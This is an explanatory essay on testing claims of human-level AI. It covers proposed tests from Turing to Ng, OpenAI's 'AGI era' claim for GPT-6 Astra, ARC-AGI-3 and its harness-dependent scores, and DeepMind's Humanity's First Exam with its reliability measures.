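# Testing Claims of Human-Level AI on Practical Tasks

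## What is claimed and what a practical test can check

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ in detail and in the evidence they require. Several companies and researchers say that AI systems have reached or nearly reached human-level ability. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for example, has spoken of an "AGI era". One way to check such claims is to give a system a practical task, meaning one that people do for its result, at work or in daily life, and compare its output with what people produce.

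A claim that a system is human-level can be checked if it means that the system does at least as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Announcements often leave out the group and the tasks. The choice of group matters because the same program might match office temps at proofreading but fall well short of professional proofreaders.

### Three claims under one name

People who call a system human-level may be making any of three claims. The every-task claim is that the system does at least as well as people on every task. The most-tasks claim is that it does so on more than half of them. The one-job claim is that it does so in a single kind of work, such as bookkeeping or customer support.

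The every-task claim is the easiest to refute. One task that people manage and the system does not is enough, provided the failure is robust, meaning that it recurs when the tester repeats the task, rewords it and supplies the tools it requires. Success on a sample of tasks cannot prove the claim. If the system matches people on all of 100 randomly drawn tasks, its true failure rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. On a list of 20,000 work activities, that could mean nearly 600 failures.

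AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine at least as good as a person at each mental skill would be much better than a person at many of them, so "very super-human" might describe it better than "human-level". The human standard is also unclear. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether any single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. A system that loses to a tax lawyer on tax law and to a roofer on roofing has therefore failed a standard that no individual meets. Failing at something nearly every adult can do is stronger evidence against the claim, because it counts whether the system is compared with specialists or with ordinary people.

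A robust failure on one task does not refute the claim that a system matches people on most tasks. To test that claim, the tester needs a defined list of tasks and a sample that was not chosen for difficulty. The result counts against the claim if the system matches people on half of the sampled tasks or fewer. Even then, "most" is ambiguous because it could refer to kinds of task or to working hours. A system might match people on 60 of 100 kinds of task that together take up only a third of working hours, and both sides could cite that result.

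The relevant evidence for the one-job claim is how the system performs on a fair sample of that job, compared with people who do it for a living. A bookkeeping system's failure to solve riddles does not count against the claim. Nor does success at one task establish general ability, as the history of chess shows. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) observed in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that the system could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

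One of the three claims can easily be true while another is false because AI ability is jagged: systems do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Adams and colleagues give the early example of IBM's Watson, which defeated two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. People's abilities are also uneven, but in familiar ways, so an employer who watches a candidate do one hard task can usually guess how they would do on easier ones, while the same guess about a machine is unsafe.

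### Four proposals, from conversation to work

The other tests react to a conversational test that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The interrogator can judge only from the typed answers, and philosophers still dispute whether behaviour is enough evidence of intelligence.

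Machines have now passed a version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, convinced 23% of judges, while GPT-4o convinced 21% despite being far more capable, so the test doesn't measure how much useful work a system can do. Laird, Wray and colleagues had already rejected it as a scientific tool in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, because it is informal, imprecise, hard to replicate and covers only part of what people mean by intelligence.

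Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the core of his proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Unlike Turing's test, the employment test also provides a scale for measuring progress, the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably. The sample jobs came from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). They include financial examiner, computer programmer and paralegal, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. A program without a body cannot do many of the listed jobs however well it reasons, so the employment test requires more than AGI in the purely cognitive sense.

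Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too hard, and planned to reply that humans do all of those things, so what else could "human-level" mean? This reply works better for humanity as a whole than for any one person, which is why MIRI calls the standard a bit unfair. MIRI adds, though, that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train for each job much faster than a person could. Nilsson also softened the test, MIRI reports, by requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that they have actually taken them over, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Employment statistics are therefore a poor measure of what machines can do, since a firm may keep its staff for reasons of law, cost or habit.

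Someone still has to judge whether an AI performs "acceptably". MIRI suggests using a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence in the United States.

The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview, quoted at length in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), in which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". His reason was the number of small skills involved, such as getting into the house, going back after a wrong turn, finding the kitchen and recognising what might be a coffee machine. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a protocol and called it a special case of Nilsson's test. A robot starts at the door of an ordinary home. It must knock or ring, explain itself, come in when invited, find the kitchen and the supplies,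 make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of AI.

On this account, a pass should show adaptability and common sense, because the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. Adams and colleagues thought the test extremely difficult to cheat, since the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore. That confidence seems a little high, because engineers can design for coffee in particular, and they have made some progress. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes a seven-jointed robot arm at the University of Edinburgh that takes spoken instructions, finds a mug by working out how to open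 unfamiliar drawers, and prepares the drink. The arm does not have to enter a stranger's home. Still, household robotics is moving quickly. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that teams had met almost all of a set of household challenges within three months, when the hardest should have taken a year or more.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the "Turing-AGI Test", which measures job performance without requiring a physical body. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and complains that businesses claim to have reached it by quietly setting a lower standard. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training the subject as a call-centre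 operator and then having it take calls, with feedback throughout. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, even if nobody would mistake it for a person.

The training period is the most interesting part of the design because it gives some evidence of how fast a system learns. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a system's score on a task at time *t*, written *S*(*t*), from the rate at which the score rises with experience, *S*′(*t*). A pocket calculator has a high *S* at arithmetic and an *S*′ of zero. Wang reserves the word "intelligence" for something close to *S*′ and calls *S* mere skill. Most tests record only *S*, but a judge who trains a newcomer on Monday and watches it on Thursday also gets at least a glimpse of *S*′. Nilsson would probably have approved, since he hoped for systems that people could teach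 to do any of thousands of jobs.

However, Ng's test is narrower than Ng's definition. Passing one assignment supports the claim that an AI can do one job, in this case call-centre work. Supporting the claim that it can do "any intellectual task" would take many judges and many jobs, and Ng doesn't say how many of either.

### What a tester has to decide

Adams and colleagues warn that a test with a poorly specified agent, task or environment may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot repeat. Specifying a test mostly means deciding where the tasks come from, which tools and budget the system gets, who grades, what counts as a pass, and which people the system is compared with.

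Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can rerun it and compare systems on equal terms. Ng objects that developers know the published tasks and end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A benchmark also becomes saturated once the best systems all score near the top. It then no longer separates them, even if they still fail at a great deal of work outside it. Adams and colleagues worry about a cruder trick, in which a developer bundles narrow programs, one for each task on the list, with a switch that selects the right one. Tuning and bundling are both much smaller problems when a judge invents the assignment and keeps it secret. But the test then loses repeatability, which Laird and colleagues also found missing in Turing's test, because two judges will set different jobs of different difficulty.

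A language model on its own returns text. To do a job, it has to work as an agent, which means acting in several steps with tools such as a browser, files or code. Its harness is the software around it that supplies those tools, along with memory, instructions and a budget. A model may complete a spreadsheet in one harness and fail in another that cannot open the file, so a score always measures the model and the harness together. Laird and colleagues described an older form of this problem, in which good behaviour can reflect clever engineering of the knowledge that the builders put in more than any property of the underlying system.

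A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its performance is what it did in a given test. A success is good evidence of capability unless luck, leaked answers or hidden help explains it. Hidden help is a current concern with robots. TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* reports that a person off to the side steered Neo, a household robot that its maker, 1X, advertised as ready for consumers. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, enough time or a clear instruction. A failure therefore counts as robust only if it persists through some changes of wording and harness.

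The grader can be an expert who compares the finished work with a list of requirements, a program that checks the answer, or the person who wanted the job done, such as the householder in the coffee example. Turing had the players type their messages so that their voices would not give them away. Ng does not require hiding from the judge which subject is the machine, so the judge could be prejudiced for or against it.

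Tests differ in what counts as a pass. Turing asked whether the interrogator would err as often with the machine as with the man. According to MIRI, the $100,000 Loebner Prize for passing a version of Turing's test was to go to a program that fooled half the judges over 30 minutes. The number of attempts also matters. If a system succeeds on four in five independent tries, it has a 96% chance of passing a test that allows one retry, but a 64% chance of passing one that requires two successes in a row. Which figure matters to an employer may depend on whether someone checks the work before it goes out.

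Finally, a claim of human-level AI depends on which people the machine is compared with. The human baseline is their measured score on the same tasks under stated conditions, so the choice of group can decide the result. Adams and colleagues had in mind a 10-year-old with a week's practice at making coffee in different homes, while Ng wants a skilled professional. An existing human exam comes with a pass mark, but Ernest Davis cautions in an analysis for the OECD that the designers of such exams assume everyone who sits them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving test for a machine would have to check that it knows a child may follow a ball into the road, which examiners take for granted in human candidates.

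## OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era" and the standards it is judged by

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can also operate ordinary computer software. Greg Brockman ended that day's press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Nobody can test that claim as stated, because it doesn't specify a set of tasks or a group of people to compare the model with. Brockman's other remarks make the claim slightly easier to test, but he hedged most of them.

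*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI model. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quotes him on when future observers would date its arrival: "I think it might be about this model". His most direct statement was "I think we're there", though he also left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) takes that exchange from the Washington Post.

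When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his answer from The New Stack. Under a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost some access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's board had declared AGI (Fortune, 2025). Without the clause, OpenAI could use the term freely and had less reason to define it first.

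Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Sources' *Trailer* announced the interview for 1 September. Yet by Siegler's account, Altman too was already inviting people to look back on this moment as the arrival of AGI. The claim is therefore best read as Brockman's personal judgement about a threshold that OpenAI declined to set.

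### The evidence from mathematics and computer use

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, emphasizes mathematics, computer use and a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic, scored 87.8%. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The proof is arguably stronger evidence than the benchmark score, because the answer was not yet known and so could not have been leaked. Very few adults could do either of these things, so the results place Astra far above the ordinary human level in mathematics, but they do not show how broad its abilities are.

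Brockman himself put more weight on computer use. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports his argument that companies have had to write a separate connector for each program they want an AI system to use, whereas an agent that can work a screen as people do can reach every tool people already use. This is a good argument about access, but it doesn't establish how well the agent does the work. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, a lead that seems too small to mark a new era.

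Broader indexes differ on how large the advance was. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra clearly first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its own index, tied with Sol and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 66.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the argument relied on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of its name and partly because of the size of the jump in scores. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a few simple inputs, such as key presses, an undo and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that the player can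 rely only on basic notions such as objects, shapes and gravity.

The score depends on how few moves the player needs. For each level,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is the human baseline. A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the system may think for as long as it likes. Later levels weigh more than early ones, and a cap prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the benchmark when it matches human action efficiency, on average, across private games that it is seeing for the first time. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026.

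This design comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring what Wang called the rate of learning, as opposed to stored skill. It fits the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the designers intended each game to take people about 20 minutes, so the benchmark tests learning over a very short period compared with the months people take to learn a trade.

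The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Many games had six or more finishers, but a typical person might well fail several. Because the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, matching it is somewhat harder than matching the average participant.

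### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

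| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that this comparison mixes two tests, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the jump is from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still very large. One would need Sol's score with the adapter Astra used to know how much of the remaining gain is specific to Astra.

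Constantin's headline goes too far the other way. OpenAI says that the settings it changed do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and preserving a model's reasoning between moves gives it no information about the games. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play worse. The kind of harness that ARC Prize had warned against in March was different. One that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. For that reason, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper ruled out harnesses for official scores, though it predicted that the best general ideas from them would end up in the providers' own products, as seems to have happened with the adapter.

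Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra did not. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This counts against ARC Prize's prediction that people would continue to use actions more efficiently than machines. According to Pixel Magazine, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and moved his estimate of when AGI will arrive to an earlier date.

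The 99.9% run was efficient in moves, but it cost $18,817 over 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated the point in September, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the format is narrow, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. Much practical work has none of these features. A client may change the brief, a supplier may not answer, and there may be no clear sign that the work is finished.

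Later results support the makers' caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. The competition uses a separate set of private games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. But if a competition entry can score that high, a high score alone is weak evidence of abilities outside the games.

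### Objections and replies

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at some trivial task an eight-year-old can do. He was responding to the every-task claim, and anyone with access to the model can test his prediction. He also said ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and doubted there will ever be a single test for AGI.

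Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson argued that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase ranks economic output above care or ethical judgement. OpenAI has also used "generally smarter than humans", to which Johnson responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Johnson concluded that Astra has not reached AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against.

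Her second set of questions seems like the right way to measure any such claim. But if nobody can say what the threshold is, nobody can say that Astra falls short of it either. The first objection is weaker as a point about testing, because a standard can rest on a value judgement and still be precise, as a list of jobs weighted by wages would be.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, was more impressed than might be expected. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote itself a compact code for each game, recording where objects were and how they interacted. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said this vindicated his argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he called the robustness of that ability the key question. He expected Astra to perform best in domains where a program can verify the answer, as in FrontierMath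 and ARC-AGI-3, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not sceptics, an early look.

Siegler, a technology writer, judged the claim that AGI had arrived by a more ordinary task. His computer still could not arrange to get his mother home from the airport.

Some of the replies supporting OpenAI add little to its case. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but he offered no test to support this, and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. The consultancy Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which divides AGI into four stages and says that the first has begun. A system at that stage works effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, and can notice gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. This amounts to the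 claim that a system can do one job.

Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, offers a better reply because it reports on actual work. Its writers had early access and gave Astra every practical task they could think of. They found that it could choose and train models, label data, and deploy and debug whole systems for about $6 an hour. One job, which took two days and cost about $100, was "basically what i'd pay a junior AI Engineer to do". They declined to judge the AGI claim, saying that they weren't qualified. The report includes no measured comparison with human engineers, so it provides only the favourable opinion of satisfied users about Astra's work in one occupation.

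### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Two months after the launch, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the same question about Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from Anthropic. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he does define AGI for his purposes, as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He points out that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He judges the model to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

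For his first test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick then told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor service. Some of the infrastructure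 the plan relied on did not exist yet, and Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. The test therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

The clearest gaps appeared in a third task, building a website that recreated a notoriously hard literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the scholarship and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and when he asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable identified none of them by itself.

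Mollick says he cannot always tell whether such a failure reflects the model's weakness, a difference in taste or his own vague instructions. His method can't resolve this difficulty of inferring capability from performance, because he chose the tasks, judged the results alone and had no person do the same work for comparison. Simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem in his tests. The remaining weakness is in judging whether the finished product is any good, which matters far more to someone who wants to delegate a job completely than to someone who will read the draft.

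### The claim against four standards

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive abilities. Marcus is one of its 33 authors. The paper builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognitive abilities into broad groups based on a century of test results. It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI.

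| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

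These scores are now out of date, and OpenAI's launch results for Astra do not include the battery. The table still shows that the headline results would add little to a new total. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so 97.6% on FrontierMath could not add a point. ARC-AGI-3 is most directly relevant to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 had seven points out of ten. Full marks there would raise the total from 57% to 60%. Any larger gain would have to come from memory, sight, hearing, knowledge or speed.

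To score on long-term memory storage, a system must take in new information from experience and keep it, for example by applying a user's corrections weeks later without a reminder. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Testers would have to decide whether that counts as memory. The equal weights are also debatable, since a deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing and so could not reach 100% either.

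In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed classifying AGI by levels instead of asking whether a system is AGI or not. The levels compare a system with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. Mollick's definition is close to the Competent level, which is much harder to reach than Forrester's stage of the same name. Astra's launch results do not establish its level, because most of them compare it with other models. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

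Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Brilliance in mathematics doesn't count toward this standard, and a robust failure at an ordinary task is enough to refute a claim to meet it. Walsh's eight-year-old is therefore a fair challenge to such a claim. Testing the claim requires a determined search for ordinary tasks that Astra fails, because record scores are the wrong sort of evidence.

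The fourth standard is OpenAI's own charter. A few silly mistakes would not refute the claim, because the charter says "most", but equality with people is not enough, because it also says "outperform". It doesn't exclude physical work, so in that respect it is as demanding as Nilsson's employment test. A fair test would sample paid work, weight it by value and compare Astra with the people who do it. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks does part of this, and under the charter's definition a GDPval score was the most relevant number OpenAI could have offered when it announced the era. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra.

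The same system can count as an AGI by one standard and not by another. A system might do most paid work better than the people now doing it, relying on files and written instructions, but retain nothing from its own experience, like GPT-5 on the memory tests. It would meet the charter's definition. It could score at most 90% on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it would not be an AGI by that standard. It would also fail Legg's standard, because ordinary people can remember the next day what a colleague told them.

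## Humanity's First Exam and the simple questions models get wrong

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark made up entirely of easy questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Models from more than one leading company get these wrong.

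*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and so miss how often it fails at easy things. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Testing a claim of "Minimal AGI" calls for a determined search for ordinary failures, and the new exam is the closest thing to one so far. Its questions, such as what colour the third letter on a sign is, aren't practical tasks in themselves, but many jobs involve counting objects, reading labels and following arrows.

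The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three close variants, which might rename the people, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture. A variant can have a different answer, but it requires the same skill. Of the prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. The 20 categories include sorting lists, editing strings of letters, tracking an object through a series of moves, and noticing that a question refers to something that never happened.

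### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. They collected 500 prompts, identified the individual skills these involved, and wrote new questions for each skill so that no model could have seen the answers. Every question had to meet three criteria. Simplicity meant that both the task and the mistake were easy to explain. Relatability meant that people could solve it with common sense or eyesight, without special knowledge. Shock value meant that a leading model's failure would look absurd beside its other abilities.

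The researchers also asked each of five models every candidate question four times, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. They filtered the variants the same way, using seven models. To cut each family down to four prompts, they removed any variant with a flaw. If none had a flaw, they removed the one that models passed most often.

Because of this selection, a score on the exam does not measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Suppose a model answers 999 out of 1,000 everyday questions correctly. If a tester keeps the one it missed and writes more like it, the model will do badly on the resulting benchmark, even though its users hardly ever see it fail. Estimating everyday performance from the exam would require knowing how many candidate questions the models had answered perfectly and how closely the candidates resembled what people really ask.

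The filter was looser than it sounds, however. Five models each answered a question four times, and one wrong answer out of the 20 was enough to include it. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the question would still be included 46% of the time. Also, of the 18 models that DeepMind went on to test, 16 came out after it had finished collecting questions, so their mistakes did not affect which questions were chosen. The filter lowers their scores only to the extent that they share the weaknesses of the older models used in it.

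Of the seven models that filtered the variants, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. Questions that only OpenAI's models tend to get wrong therefore had fewer chances to enter the exam, which may account for some of OpenAI's lead.

### How many answers have to be right

The 18 models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and range from small, cheap models to the most powerful ones. Each answered every prompt six times, with no search engine, code or other tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the correct ones. In a later audit, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right.

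Kelly and colleagues scored the answers with two measures that treat repeated attempts in opposite ways. If a model gives *n* answers to a prompt and *c* of them are correct, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers, drawn at random from the *n*, is correct. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* are. When *k* is 1, both equal *c*/*n*, the ordinary accuracy.

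A model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of those answers include a correct one. Its pass^4 is only 33% (C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15), because the one wrong answer appears in 10 of the 15 possible sets of four.

The exam's main score is family pass^4, which multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family. Passing therefore requires all 16 answers, four to each prompt, to be correct. The table below shows the results for eight of the models. Its last column shows the score calculated for each model if it had the same accuracy but its errors were completely random.

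| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Four attempts at one prompt (pass^4) | All 16 answers in a family (family pass^4) | 16 answers with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
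| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right and average 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real average is close to the figure for four answers, so asking the same question again makes little difference to the leading models. They nearly always repeat a success on the same prompt, and they tend to keep failing the prompts they get wrong.

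GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so it almost never gets a prompt right on some attempts and wrong on others. Its whole shortfall comes from about eleven prompts, spread over about ten families, that it misses nearly every time. Weaker models are less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets at least one of four attempts right on 83.6% of prompts, but all four on only 52.6%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

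Kelly and colleagues put most emphasis on the Family Reliability Gap. This is the difference between family pass^4 and family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. Almost every model scores 100% or just under on family pass@4, and Kelly and colleagues take the gap as a measure of how often a model that can solve a family fails to do so reliably. That seems too generous to the models, because one that always solved one prompt in a family and never solved the other three would still score 100% on family pass@4. The pass@4 for single prompts is a better guide to what a model can do, and it is 97% to 98% for the top five.

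A common way to check a model's answer is to ask again and see whether it changes, but this would catch very few of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on this exam. Errors on different prompts, however, are close to independent, even within a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were fully independent across prompts, it would get 77.4% of families entirely right, and it actually gets 80.5%.

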